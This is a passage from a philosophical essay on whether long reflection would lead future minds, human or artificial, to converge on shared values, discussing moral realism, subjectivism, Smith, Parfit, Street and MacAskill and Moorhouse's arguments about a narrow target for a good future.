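Other critics ask why the argument should cover minds of *every* kind. The paper *General purpose intelligence* defends Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Its stated purpose is to get people who assume that a clever enough AI would work out the right morality to argue for that assumption. A realist can reply that the thesis is about goals and not beliefs, so a machine that wanted only paperclips could still know that making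 them was wrong. This reply would save the second premise, but it wouldn't help Daniel, who needs later minds to do what is right as well as know it.

### Experiences that show their own value

Ruth has toothache. She doesn't infer that the pain is bad from a theory, or from what her friends say about toothache. Its badness seems as plain to her as its throbbing. If experiences really do show their value to whoever has them, a realist has the self-evident starting points that the previous argument lacked:

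1. Anyone who has an experience can learn directly how good or bad it is.
2. What she learns about it is equally true of the same experience in anyone else.
3. Future minds will be able to have whatever experiences they disagree about.
4. So future minds would come to agree about the value of experiences.

Anti-realists reject the first premise. They can accept that Ruth desperately wants the pain to stop, but they deny that she has observed a further fact, that the pain is bad whatever anyone wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that if anti-realism is true, experiences have no shared, obvious and objective qualities that indicate how valuable they are. Ruth may answer that she is more certain that her toothache is bad than she is of any theory that says otherwise. That seems reasonable, but her certainty would feel the same if evolution had simply given her a very strong wish for the pain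 to end.

If a mind could have the same throbbing sensation and not mind it, then having the sensation isn't enough to show everyone that it is bad. A defender of the argument could reply that a sensation nobody minds isn't pain. But then everyone in pain minds it by definition, and the argument gives no reason to think that aliens or machines are ever in pain.

The second premise matters most for Ruth's campaign. Marcus has toothache too and agrees that it is bad, but he doesn't mind that animals suffer in the wild. If the badness is in the experience itself, it can't matter whose experience it is, and Marcus is mistaken. But if he has learnt only that his toothache is bad *for him*, he can know everything about pain and care no more about wild animals than before.

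The third premise is doubtful because possible experiences are so numerous and strange. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that computers could support a vast range of them, including some that a person couldn't have while remaining essentially the same person. Ruth might send a modified copy of herself to try one and report back. But then she would be relying on testimony, and the point of the argument was that people could see the value for themselves.

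If all these difficulties have answers, people would agree about the value of experiences, but perhaps not about anything else. Marcus may think that an untouched forest is valuable even if nobody ever experiences it, and no experience can show him that he is wrong. I expect intense pain would teach reflective people something about value, as a hedonist might say, but they would have to agree on much more than that to agree about what to do with a galaxy.

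### Reasons and the desires of rational agents

Michael Smith's argument starts from the concept of a reason. His book *The Moral Problem* (1994) addresses a puzzle that Hubin summarises in *Converging on values* (1999). We believe that moral statements are objective and that they motivate us, but motivation seems to depend on desires, which are subjective. Smith distinguishes what moves a person, which depends on her actual desires, from what she has reason to do, which depends on what she would desire if she were fully rational. He then claims that such reasons can exist only if all fully rational agents would converge in their desires. If such reasons do exist, Daniel would get the motivation he needs as well as the agreement, because the convergence is in desires.

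On Smith's account, a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. She isn't depressed or apathetic, and she wants her desires to be coherent and justified. Smith doesn't specify what she ends up wanting, because if he did, he could guarantee convergence by calling anyone who disagreed irrational.

An obvious difficulty is that people have different tastes, and information doesn't seem to change them. Smith likes beer, for example, and someone else likes wine. Smith replies that a person's tastes are part of her circumstances. He can agree that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to the wine bar. Rational agents with different tastes could therefore still converge on what to want in each set of circumstances.

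Sobel admires this move but thinks it works only for tastes. He borrows an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. Gibbard's opposition to cruelty is instead an *ideal*, because he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. For Smith's kind of convergence, rational agents would have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then share all the ideals, personal as well as moral. Some people, for example, want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, but don't think others are irrational for not bothering.

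Smith's first argument that reasons require so much agreement is that people can argue about reasons only if they are talking about the same thing. If Ruth uses "reason" to mean a reason for Ruth, and Marcus uses it to mean a reason for Marcus, they are talking past each other. Sobel answers that they can still argue about what a third person has reason to do, because this depends on what that person would want after deliberating properly, which is as much a matter of fact as how red wine affects their body.

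Smith's second argument is that without convergence, a person's reasons would depend on the desires she happened to start with. He thinks this would be arbitrary, and that arbitrary considerations lose their authority. Sobel replies that this assumes what Smith has to prove. Sobel could rationally have preferred vanilla ice cream, but he likes chocolate, and this gives him a reason to choose it. He also points out that on Smith's view, if rational agents failed to converge, nobody would have a reason to do anything, not even to avoid pain. He finds this hard to take seriously.

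Smith's claim is more plausible if it covers only moral reasons. A torturer's reason to stop doesn't look much like a *moral* reason if he would have lacked it had he started out with different desires. But this narrower claim supports only a weaker conclusion, and even that follows only if there are moral reasons that don't depend on what someone desired to begin with. The way people talk can't settle whether such reasons exist. People once talked about witches in a way that presupposed some women had magical powers, though none did.

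Smith therefore needed separate evidence that rational agents would converge, and in 1994 he appealed mainly to the agreement that moral argument had produced in the past. Sobel replied that much of this agreement had other causes. He also noted that Smith needs convergence among all possible rational agents, not just actual people, since otherwise we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters.

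Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) accepted that his defence of convergence had failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, named after Singer and Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds satisfying grounds for rejecting them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, while Shcanlon becomes a contractualist, who thinks that morality consists of principles people could justify to one another. Smith would like to say that the ideal reasoner is the one who starts from credible premises, but he can't identify credible premises as those that lead to the moral truth, because he was relying on the agreement of ideal reasoners to show that there is a moral truth. In the book he had blamed such deadlocks on group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now thinks he never explained how to recognise either without assuming the answer.

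Smith still defends convergence, now with a new argument. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard for what makes a good one. A good parasite, for example, gets its nourishment from its host. An agent is something that forms beliefs and acts to satisfy its desires, so agents too can be better or worse as agents. The best agents do what they have reason to do, and do it *robustly*, meaning that they would still have succeeded if circumstances had been somewhat different.

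Smith argues that all ideal agents would share two desires, whatever else they wanted. One is that all agents have the abilities they need to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires. The other is not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities, except when that person's desires require interfering with someone else. He reasons that an agent's success is fragile if her later self may undo her plans or other people may get in her way, and that it becomes more robust if every ideal agent has these two desires. An agent who lacks them, he says, is open to criticism and can use self-control to act as if she had them.

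A dictator might object that he is already safe enough, because he can crush anyone who interferes with him. Smith answers that this safety is also fragile, since the dictator might have been less powerful. That is true, and it seems to show that agents in general are safer in a world where everyone has the two desires. But it doesn't obviously follow that someone with very secure power, the sort of person Daniel has to worry about, is making a mistake if he lacks them.

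The new argument would also leave many questions open. Sobel distinguishes thin agreement, such as two people both wanting to listen to music, from thick agreement, such as both wanting to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* very loud. A shared wish to help everyone and interfere with no one is thicker than a shared wish to be rational, but it doesn't determine what the helped people should do with their freedom or resolve the disagreement between Ruth and Marcus. Smith counts kangaroos, magpies and great white sharks as agents, so ideal agents would presumably want to help them too, but it isn't clear what they would do when a shark wants to eat a seal.

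### Parfit's mountain

Shinger and Shcanlon got stuck because each had a good theory that conflicted with the other's. Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the conflict goes away when philosophers improve the theories enough. He considered three traditions, and his argument goes roughly as follows:

1. In its best form, Kantian ethics tells us to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept.
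2. Everyone has reasons to want things to go as well as possible, judged impartially, and other considerations don't decisively outweigh these reasons.
3. So the principles that everyone could rationally will are those whose universal acceptance would make things go best. This is the best form of consequentialism, the tradition that judges by results.
4. These are very probably also the principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which is what contractualism tells us to follow.

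Parfit argues that Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists are "climbing the same mountain on different sides". If he is right, people who reason carefully within any of the three traditions could expect to reach the same moral conclusions.

Much of the criticism concerns the second step. If the best principles told a father to save two strangers and let his own daughter drown, he might well think he had a decisive reason to reject them. Parfit's defenders can answer that a world in which parents favour their own children probably goes better, so the best principles would allow it. Philosophers from all three traditions have also complained that Parfit misdescribes their views, and that he gets them to agree only by leaning towards one of the others. Parfit said that he wanted the best version of each theory rather than the most faithful one. That is a reasonable aim for a philosophy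 book, but it weakens the prediction that reflection would lead people to agree, because a real Kantian might reflect for a very long time without accepting Parfit's version of Kantianism.

Marius Baumann (not the Tobias Baumann who wrote about moral advocacy) raises a different objection in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (2018). He grants for the sake of argument that the three theories agree about which acts are right and wrong, but argues that they still disagree about *why*. A consequentialist thinks an act is right because of its results, and a Kantian couldn't accept that explanation and remain a Kantian.

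He compares this with a familiar problem in science, where two contradictory theories can fit all the same evidence. Similarly, a passenger whose train is late can't tell from the platform whether the cause is an engine fault, a staff shortage or a signal failure. If moral theories agree in all their verdicts, we can't use those verdicts to work out which theory is true. They can't all be true, and we would have no more reason to believe one than another, so perhaps we shouldn't believe any of them. Parfit's attempt to defend moral realism by removing disagreement may therefore have given its opponents a new argument.

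Marius Baumann considers three replies. The first is that something other than verdicts about right and wrong could break the tie, such as a theory's simplicity or what it implies about which outcomes are good. He thinks other realists might use this reply, but Parfit wanted to reconcile the traditions rather than pick a winner. The second is that one theory is true even though we can't discover which. Parfit can't say this, because he held that if people would disagree deeply even in ideal conditions, we couldn't rationally believe that there were truths for them to find. The third is that only the verdicts matter. This resembles the view, usually held by *anti*-realists about science, that scientific theories need only fit what we can observe. But Baumann admits that ethics may be different, and that we could perhaps be satisfied with knowing which acts are right.

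For Daniel's purposes, disagreement about explanations matters only if it leads to different choices at some point. If two groups agreed about every choice they would ever face, including how to use distant galaxies, they would build the same things, and it wouldn't matter to the inhabitants why the groups had built them.

It might do so in at least two ways. First, the agreement could hold only in familiar cases. Parfit seems to have had a broader agreement in mind, since he thought that basic moral truths, such as that pain is bad, hold in any possible world. But the cases philosophers use to test theories mostly involve ordinary people in trouble. When people meet something new, such as a mind that can make a million copies of itself in an afternoon, they have to extend their theories, probably by asking why the old verdicts were right. If their answers differ, they may disagree about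 the new case, just as the passenger's three explanations all fit the late train but have different implications for whether she should wait for the next one.

People who agree about which acts are right can also disagree about which of the permitted acts is best. Two groups might agree that filling a galaxy with blissful minds and filling it with forests are both permissible, while each thinks the other's preferred galaxy is nearly worthless. Parfit's argument won't resolve this disagreement, because its principles are the ones that make things go *best*, and Ruth and Marcus can both accept that formula while disagreeing about what is best. Parfit settles what is best by relying on truths about what everyone has reason to want, so his argument still needs people to discover those truths.

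### A shared attractor without moral truth

Values might also converge without any moral truth to discover. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt defends what he calls the *convergent morality thesis*, the view that the idealised values of some non-tiny fraction of possible minds would roughly match each other and what we would end up thinking was good. He is about 75 per cent confident in it, up from 60 per cent two years earlier, though he says the figure doesn't feel robust.

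His reasons come from how reflection seems to work in humans. People can predictably improve their moral views by reflecting, and the answers they reach would often have persuaded their former selves. When clever people have thought long and hard about a subject, he expects to move towards their views more than he expects them to move towards his. If he had to put someone in charge of the universe, he would care more about whether they would make a serious effort to work out what is right than about what they believe now. All this seems to him more true of ethics than of aesthetics, but less secure than it is for mathematics.

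He argues that reflection leads at least some range of possible minds to the same values, perhaps because of the logic of social life and a shared evolutionary history. He finds it fairly implausible that this convergence would stop somewhere between human minds and alien ones. If other social species evolved under similar pressures, they might therefore reach the same values too.

The evidence from human experience could have other explanations. One reader replied that it shows some shared assumptions and methods, but not enough overlap for full convergence. The same reader suggested that people might agree because they conform, which would give us no reason to expect agreement from societies we have never dealt with. Another thought there would certainly be some convergence, but that people often overstate how much. The example of the keys also depends on who might receive them. Cotton-Barratt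 might happily give them to a thoughtful stranger from another country, but he would presumably hesitate to give them to a thoughtful being that had only ever cared about paperclips.

Cotton-Barratt's 75 per cent also includes the possibility that minds in distant places arrive at shared aims through a grand bargain. He thinks this could realistically happen even if they never communicate, because each can predict what the others would do in return. A reader objected that minds make such a deal when they don't converge. Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure the two can be clearly separated, since minds that notice the bargain might take it into account in their own reflection. The distinction affects how much Daniel can infer from the 75 per cent. Cotton-Barratt gives only 45 per cent to the possibility that human values, developing through reflection alone, converge on something some aliens would share.

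Evolution often produces the same solution twice. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that flight evolved more than once, although only a tiny fraction of possible genomes produce working wings. But wings are alike because all flying animals move through much the same air. Social life might similarly give every species the same problems, such as how to share food or deal with cheats, but it is less clear that it gives them the problem of what to live for.

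Cotton-Barratt tests this by imagining one society that fundamentally values paperclips and another that fundamentally values staples. Both would probably conclude that theft is wrong, and both might come to favour something like a utilitarian way of allocating resources, because these rules help a society produce whatever it wants. The two societies could therefore end up with similar laws, but they would still disagree about whether to value paperclips or staples, however long they reflected.

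He doubts that human beings are like this. He thinks much of our morality developed because it helped to make more humans, but that when we reflect we seem to go beyond that purpose, and may eventually leave it behind. He also takes seriously the possibility that part of morality is derivable, like the rule against theft, and part is not, like the love of staples. If so, Ruth and Marcus's descendants could agree completely about property, promises and fair shares but still disagree about whether to leave the foxes alone.

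## Arguments that reflection would leave values apart

If Ruth and Marcus's descendants are still arguing about the foxes after a million years of careful thought, perhaps neither side has made a mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse think we should expect this kind of disagreement if subjectivism is true. They argue that reflection alone can't settle many ethical questions, and that people who answer even one of them differently may want almost completely different futures.

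### The argument from subjectivism

On the simplest form of subjectivism, later people would converge accurately, from Ruth's point of view, only if they came to share her present preferences, and they can't come to share everyone's. Some preferences are also about the person who has them. Ruth cares much more about avoiding starvation herself than about people in general avoiding it, and nobody in the year 5000 will share that special concern for her.

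Idealised values offer more hope, because people who want different things now might want the same things after reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that they probably wouldn't. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Either one idealising procedure is correct for everyone, or the right procedure for each person depends on that person's own attitudes.
2. Subjectivists have no good reason to believe in a procedure that is correct for everyone.
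3. Personal procedures start from different convictions and follow different rules, so they are unlikely to give the same answers to all the questions that matter.
4. So if subjectivism is true, people probably wouldn't converge.

The second step appeals to the usual reason for being a subjectivist, which is doubt that anything in ethics is objectively correct. An objectively correct way to reflect seems just as doubtful. Suppose a philosopher tells Ruth that the correct way to reflect is always to favor simple principles over strong intuitions. If she doesn't want to reflect like that, she can ask why she should care what it would lead her to value. A realist could answer that reflecting this way leads to the truth, but a subjectivist can't.

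This step is open to question, because someone can doubt that there are moral facts and still think that anybody reasons better with true, consistent beliefs than with false or contradictory ones. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think that removing factual mistakes and inconsistencies does far too little to make people converge. Smith's trouble with Shinger and Shcanlon, who were both well informed and consistent, suggests that this is right.

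Ruth's case illustrates the third step. She believes that equal pains matter equally, but she also feels that it would be absurd to police every fox. These convictions conflict because foxes hurt rabbits. If she gives more weight to simple principles, she may end up wanting to redesign nature, but if she gives more weight to intuitions, she may qualify her principle and move closer to Marcus. She could also limit how far reflection may take her from her present views, or accept a little inconsistency. She could do any of these without getting a fact about foxes wrong. If reflection could lead Ruth alone to several different views, people who start from different convictions could end up with very different values.

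Some people who commented on the argument said they expect to care, after reflection, about others getting what they want, particularly others who now resemble them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would be a reason to expect convergence even without moral truth, but they doubt it is a strong one, because reflection may change everyone so much. They compare this hope to a six-year-old's certainty that she and a classmate will be best friends forever. The wish to give people what they want also doesn't settle which people to create, or what to do when their wants conflict.

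### Two utilitarians and a galaxy

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "free parameters" for questions that reflection leaves open, which each person could answer differently. To show how many there are, they imagine two people who have converged on classical utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Call them Priya and Tom. They already agree about ethics more than almost any two people alive, but suppose they have to decide what to do with a galaxy.

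Priya and Tom first need to agree on what pleasure is. Parfit pointed out that people take pleasure in quenching a thirst, listening to music, solving a puzzle, reading a tragedy and knowing that their child is happy, and he found no distinctive quality that these experiences share. Philosophers call this the heterogeneity problem. Priya might decide that pleasure is any experience people like while having it, while Tom might decide that it is a particular warm feeling, which the puzzle and the tragedy mostly lack.

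Perhaps Priya and Tom could look at how an experience works instead of how it feels. Some states of mind attract whoever is in them and others repel, so they could aim for the most attractive ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this idea interesting but don't think it would produce agreement. Many people value experiences that don't otherwise attract them, such as leaving their comfort zone, or that would repel them in other circumstances, such as hard exercise. People can also crave an experience without thinking it valuable. Tom could therefore accept everything the scientists told him about attraction and still deny that it was what he meant by pleasure.

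Priya and Tom also have to decide which physical systems can feel pleasure. Disagreement about digital minds alone would make their ideal galaxies completely different. Even if they agreed that computers can feel pleasure, they would still have to choose between vast numbers of simple minds and fewer, larger ones. This is partly an engineering problem, which AI advisers could solve if Priya and Tom first agreed on what to measure.

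Finally, they have to choose among the huge range of experiences that computers could support. Priya might come to think that the best experience is a kind of serenity, and Tom a kind of ecstasy, and if anti-realism is true, neither is wrong.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think Priya would probably find Tom's favourite experience much less valuable than her own. They expect the value an experience produces per unit of resources to have a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few experiences produce enormously more than the rest and the vast majority produce less than half as much as the best. Suppose that, by Priya's measure, her favourite produces 1,000 units of value per star and a typical alternative produces 10. If Tom fills the galaxy with a typical alternative, Priya gets 1 per cent of the value she could have had. To avoid such a loss, shared human tastes would have to lead Priya and Tom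 to the same experience, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

The comparison to needles in a haystack may be too pessimistic. Priya and Tom have similar brains, so whatever one of them finds wonderful might well strike the other as quite good. But people who aren't utilitarians must also agree on what else makes a life go well, whether anything matters apart from lives, and how to weigh different goods against each other. If some goods matter less the more of them there are, they must also agree on how quickly the value of those goods declines.

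### How strong optimisation drives similar values apart

People who agree about ordinary cases may still disagree about the most extreme ones. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not suffering. Preference-satisfaction theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Both favour curing malaria, because sick people have less pleasure and get less of what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this agreement to break down once people have as much health and wealth as they can use and can design lives very precisely. A life designed purely for pleasure might resemble a single undifferentiated state of bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. A preference-satisfaction theorist would consider this life poor, and by that standard it might get worse as the bliss increased.

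An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the first 4 units of resources go on health, and each is worth 1 to both theorists. After that, the hedonist spends everything on bliss and the preference-satisfaction theorist spends everything on satisfying projects, and neither sees any value in the other's spending. With 4 units to spend, they would make identical choices. With 5 units, each would get 80 per cent of the possible value from the other's choice. With 1,000 units, each would get 0.4 per cent. Neither theorist has changed their mind about anything, but they have run out of things that both of them want. (They might find a design that suits them both fairly well, but that would be a compromise and not convergence.)

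More time could therefore make Daniel's position worse. He expects later people to be wiser, but they will also be much more powerful, and differences in values that hardly matter now could matter a great deal to them.

### Is a mostly-great future such a narrow target?

Priya and Tom's disagreement is a disaster only if the future has to be almost exactly right to be mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend this premise in an earlier essay, *No Easy Eutopia*, which they summarise in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* They measure value with gambles, so one future is twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between it and extinction in a few hundred years is as good as getting the other for certain.

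They then describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war, Earth is a natural paradise, and animals hardly suffer. The authors compare getting this future for certain with a gamble that offers a 10 per cent chance of the best possible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction, and they admit that their own intuitions strongly favour the utopia. By their measure, this preference implies that the utopia is worth more than a tenth of the best future. Someone who would still choose the utopia if the gamble's chance of success were 50 per cent values it at more than half, and so considers it already mostly great. The target would then be fairly wide, since many different futures might be about as good as this one.

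The authors conclude that the intuition is mistaken, partly because there are so many ways to go wrong. The ideal society might have a small population of extremely happy people or a vast population of less happy ones, and on many views, choosing the wrong one loses nearly all the possible value. The summary lists a dozen further issues, including digital minds, equality, how to trade happiness against suffering, and what to do if value can be infinite. The authors suggest that the value of the future is a product of factors like these. If there are thirteen factors, a future that scores 90 per cent on each achieves only about a quarter of the best possible value. It would need to average about 95 per cent to achieve half, and a zero on any factor would make the whole future worthless.

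The critical post *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* extends this model to hundreds of factors. The average future might then achieve only about 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one, so improving the quality of the future would probably matter more than survival, even if it were extremely hard to do. For example, 200 independent factors that average 0.8 give about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. But the factors may not be independent. A civilisation that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about population size too. If it had a 50% chance of getting every factor right and a 50% chance of getting every factor wrong, the average would be one half, however many factors there were. So near-best futures can be a small share of the possible futures without being unlikely.

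It is also unclear why all the factors should multiply. Multiplication seems right if most future beings are digital and not conscious, because it would then hardly matter how equally they share their wealth. It seems less right for a society whose only flaw is that it bans a harmless drug.

The paper's other argument is about how value grows with resources. If value grows linearly, a mostly-great future has to put most of the galaxies within reach to something very close to their best use. The paper calls views like this *fussy*, and views that count many futures as nearly ideal *easygoing*. All easygoing views are bounded, but many bounded views are also fussy.

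Some bounded views set a limit on the value of the whole universe. Suppose that *G* good galaxies have a value of *G*/(*G* + 1,000,000), and that a million good galaxies already exist far beyond our reach. If we add 10,000 more, the last one adds about 99 per cent as much value as the first. Our additions bring the total so little closer to the limit that the view is almost linear over the range we can affect.

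Other bounded views set a low limit on the difference that humanity can make, but they may still be fussy if they count good and bad things separately. Suppose that *r* good galaxies are worth *r*/(*r* + 1), and that *r* terrible ones subtract the same amount. With 9,999 good galaxies and one terrible one, the total is 0.9999 − 0.5, which is just under half of the best possible. On a view like this, in the authors' model, a future can fall short of mostly-great if even one unit of resources in 10²² goes towards something bad.

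A view escapes this problem if its limit is low, applies to the difference humanity makes, and is applied only after subtracting the bad from the good. The single terrible galaxy then makes almost no difference, since 9,998/9,999 is still about 0.9999. But such a view oddly gives 99 per cent of the possible value to a future with 5,050 good galaxies and 4,950 terrible ones, because the net total is 100. Another objection is that bounded views go wrong about terrible futures. If there is a limit on how bad things can get, then once things are bad enough, the view would accept a high probability of astronomical suffering for a small chance of a little happiness. If there is no such limit, even a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of a wonderful one, and extinction starts to look attractive.

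These are serious objections to bounded views as theories of what is *really* good, but subjectivists don't believe anything is good in that sense. If a subjectivist thinks the common-sense utopia is good enough, that intuition is mistaken only if it wouldn't survive their own reflection. If ethics has as many free parameters as MacAskill and Moorhouse say, the intuition would survive for some people. MacAskill thinks his idealised values are much more likely to be close to common sense if different minds hardly converge. So the narrow target is hardest to defend if subjectivism is true, which is also when the argument most depends on it.

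People with easygoing values also have a reason to join Daniel. For them, a future without convergence (*s* in the worked example) is still fairly good, which makes survival more valuable.

### Ruth's many idealised selves

The argument from subjectivism compares one person's idealised values with another's, but a person may not have a single set. Gloor argues this by drawing on Joe Carlsmith, who doubts that idealised values can give subjectivists a privileged standard of what is good. Ruth has many possible idealised selves, and it is hard to say what would make any one of them the right one.

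Ruth could pick the self who knows everything, but what that self values may depend on the order in which she learned things. A book that would have changed her life at twenty may not move her if she has already read its critics. Even once she knew everything, she would still have to choose between her principle about pain and her feeling about foxes, with no further facts to help her. She could instead use whichever procedure she prefers now, but her present opinions about how to reflect may be as confused as her other opinions, so it is odd to let them overrule the rest. Or she could use the procedure that her idealised self would recommend, but she can't identify that self until she has chosen a procedure. Nearly any procedure could pass this test anyway, since even a Ruth whom it had turned into a lover of paperclips would presumably approve of it.

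Carlsmith concludes that people can be wrong about how to get what they already value and can choose how much to trust their various hypothetical selves, but at some point they must "actively create" themselves.

Gloor reaches a similar conclusion by considering life in his comfortable retreat. After years alone, Ruth might be lonely, but if she invited friends, she might start to care about their approval. People normally think and argue partly to compete for status, so in a retreat without competition she might think more honestly, or she might adopt values that she could never live by outside. The outside world would be on pause, with nobody to rescue, so she might never develop the devotion that comes from seeing people in desperate need. And if people grow more attached to a principle each time they reconcile it with everything else they know, the principles Ruth met first would have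 an advantage.

Reflection also has traps, such as an experiment with simulated pleasures that could go on for centuries and leave Ruth with no other interests. Gloor also imagines a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other values to eat more of it. They might feel that they had been convinced of a morality about sweets.

Ruth's values would be under-defined if different runs of her reflection gave different answers, or if she finished reflecting and found that no answer stood out. Gloor compares "doing good" to "athletic fitness". A marathon runner and a sprinter are both very fit, and it makes no sense to ask which of them has the truly fit body. Parfit thought that philosophers from different traditions were climbing the same mountain, but Gloor suspects there are several. He admits that these might turn out to be foothills of one enormous mountain that nobody has seen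 yet.

Ruth's possible selves probably agree about a lot. For example, she is unlikely to end up in favour of torturing cats, whatever order she reads her books in. Gloor adds that many of the points left open would not affect what a person does day to day. But they might matter a lot if she were deciding what to do with a galaxy.

Daniel's prediction depends partly on how Ruth would feel about the selves she didn't become. If she would be content with what any of them wanted, later people could come to hold many different values that she would accept, and she can be more optimistic. But if each of her possible selves would find the futures the others wanted nearly worthless, she can't count on even her own possible selves converging.

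### Evolution and the starting point of reflection

In the last section, moral truth was the best hope of bringing very different minds together. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists can't explain how we would have come to know moral truths. People nearly everywhere think that they have reason to stay alive, to help their own children before strangers, and to return favours. Creatures who thought the opposite would have died early or attacked their young, so they would have left few descendants. She thinks that natural selection influenced our moral judgements indirectly. In her view, it gave our ancestors basic feelings that some things call for certain responses, as chimpanzees seem to feel about helping those who have groomed them, and these feelings strongly influence the judgements we now make in words.

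Street expects that if we had evolved differently, our values would have been different even after reflection. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel called on to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them. If we had evolved more like ants, we might care about our own survival only because it was useful to the colony. Street calls the details of this picture speculative but thinks its outline is secure enough to be worth pursuing.

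Street then asks realists how these evolutionary pressures are related to the moral truth. If there is no relation, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by an extraordinary coincidence. If there is a relation, it must be that our ancestors survived better because they could detect moral truths. Street thinks this is bad science. It is simpler to say that people who felt they should care for their children did so, and more of their children survived as a result. The same kind of explanation accounts for why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders. We can hardly explain that tendency by saying that outsiders really matter less.

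A realist may reply that reflection can correct evolution's influence on our values, because people have reflected on their values for thousands of years and changed many of them. Street agrees that reflection has had a large influence, but argues that people reflect by testing some of their values against others. If evolution has contaminated all of them, the values people use to test the others are contaminated too.

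Street concludes that value depends on our attitudes, wherever they came from, and that people make mistakes about value when they judge things in ways their other values wouldn't support on reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against convergence from a similar view. If Street is right to reject realism and they are right about what subjectivism implies, broad convergence is very unlikely. Her argument gives less reason to expect humans to disagree with one another, since they share an evolutionary history. If realism is true, they might agree completely and still be wrong about what is valuable.

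Realists have several other replies:

- **The ability to know moral truths might be a by-product.** Nobody evolved to do astrophysics, but people can do it because they evolved other abilities. Street answers that knowing moral truths would take a highly specialised ability, and that this is as unlikely to arise by accident as an eye. Her answer is weaker against a realist like Huemer, who thinks that people know moral truths through the same general power of reasoning that they use in mathematics.

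- **Evolution might have tracked the truth.** Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this idea all fail, and that realists can therefore resist the dilemma.

- **Moral facts might be natural facts.** Perhaps being good just is having some natural property, which our ancestors could have noticed as they noticed predators and fires. Street replies that we would still have to work out *which* natural property it is, and that we would have to rely on our evolved values to do so.

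- **The argument might prove too much.** *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a Harvard seminar, sets out the common response that the same reasoning would undermine realism about reasons for *belief*. It seems crazy to say that what the evidence supports depends on our attitudes. Street does think she can extend her argument to reasons for belief, so she would have to accept a conclusion that many people would treat as a sign that something had gone wrong.

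- **The dilemma might add nothing new.** Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, takes a single normative claim and argues that a realist can accept one side of the dilemma if the claim is true and the other side if it is false. Suppose, for example, that pain really is bad. Then evolution gave us a true belief when it made us hate pain, even though it did so for unrelated reasons. If pain isn't bad, our values are badly wrong, and a realist should be willing to admit it.

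Pain is probably the realist's best example, but Street raises the problem of sensations that nobody minds. If a patient takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy the sensation in his broken leg, he hardly seems to have any reason to stop it for its own sake. So the badness of pain seems to depend on our minding it, which is an attitude. A realist can answer that pain may depend on how we *feel* about a sensation without its badness depending on what we *judge* to be good. That reply seems fair, and it would let realists keep the badness of pain as a moral truth. But this is only one truth, and Priya and Tom already agreed on it.

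Street's argument could still change what Ruth should do. Her 20 per cent confidence in realism gave a 10 per cent chance of convergence. If Street persuades her to halve the chance that people would find the moral truth and act on it, the chance of convergence falls to 5 per cent, below the break-even point of 6.5 per cent. But this assumes that people would certainly not converge if subjectivism were true. If there is even a 2 per cent chance that they would, the total rises to 6.6 per cent. The argument from subjectivism would need to be almost conclusive to support Ruth's campaign in this example, and its narrow-target premise isn't nearly that secure.

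### If moral realism is true

The argument from subjectivism doesn't apply if realism is true, because the free parameters then have correct settings. If Priya prefers serenity and Tom prefers ecstasy, at least one of them is wrong about which is better, and stronger reasons might bring them to agree. But they might also be unable to discover the truth.

Realism also changes Carlsmith's problem, because the best idealising procedure would be the one most likely to find the truth. But Ruth and Marcus might disagree about which procedure that is, and they would have no independent way to check. Gloor says that under realism, it would be obvious when to stop reflecting and commit to a view, because people would do so once they knew enough to see the correct answer. However, the traps in the retreat would be no less dangerous, because someone who has fallen for the delicious sweet also thinks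 they have seen the correct answer.

Strong optimisation would still turn small differences into large ones, and the narrow-target premise would be more secure than before. If there is a fact about how good the common-sense utopia is, our fondness for it could be a mistake, and people who had found most of the moral truth could still lose most of the value.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is more likely overall if moral realism is true, though far from guaranteed. They expect the correct moral view to seem very strange to most people, perhaps even alien, because what is good need not resemble what humans happen to want. People might therefore come to know what is good without being motivated to pursue it.

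## Evidence from history, philosophers and experiments

We have no direct evidence of where a million years of reflection would lead, so we have to rely on evidence from shorter and messier processes. Societies have changed their values over centuries, though often for reasons that had little to do with careful thought. Philosophers think carefully about ethics, but rarely for more than forty or fifty years. Experimenters can control how people think about a dilemma, but usually only for a minute or two.

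### Values around the world since 1981

The World Values Survey has repeatedly questioned people around the world since the early 1980s. According to its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), people's values change predictably as their societies become richer and better educated, and as they live longer and have fewer children. Religious doctrine becomes less important to them, and they expect individuals to plan their own lives without deferring to their families. The survey's organisers conclude that humanity is in the middle of an "emancipatory moral progression".

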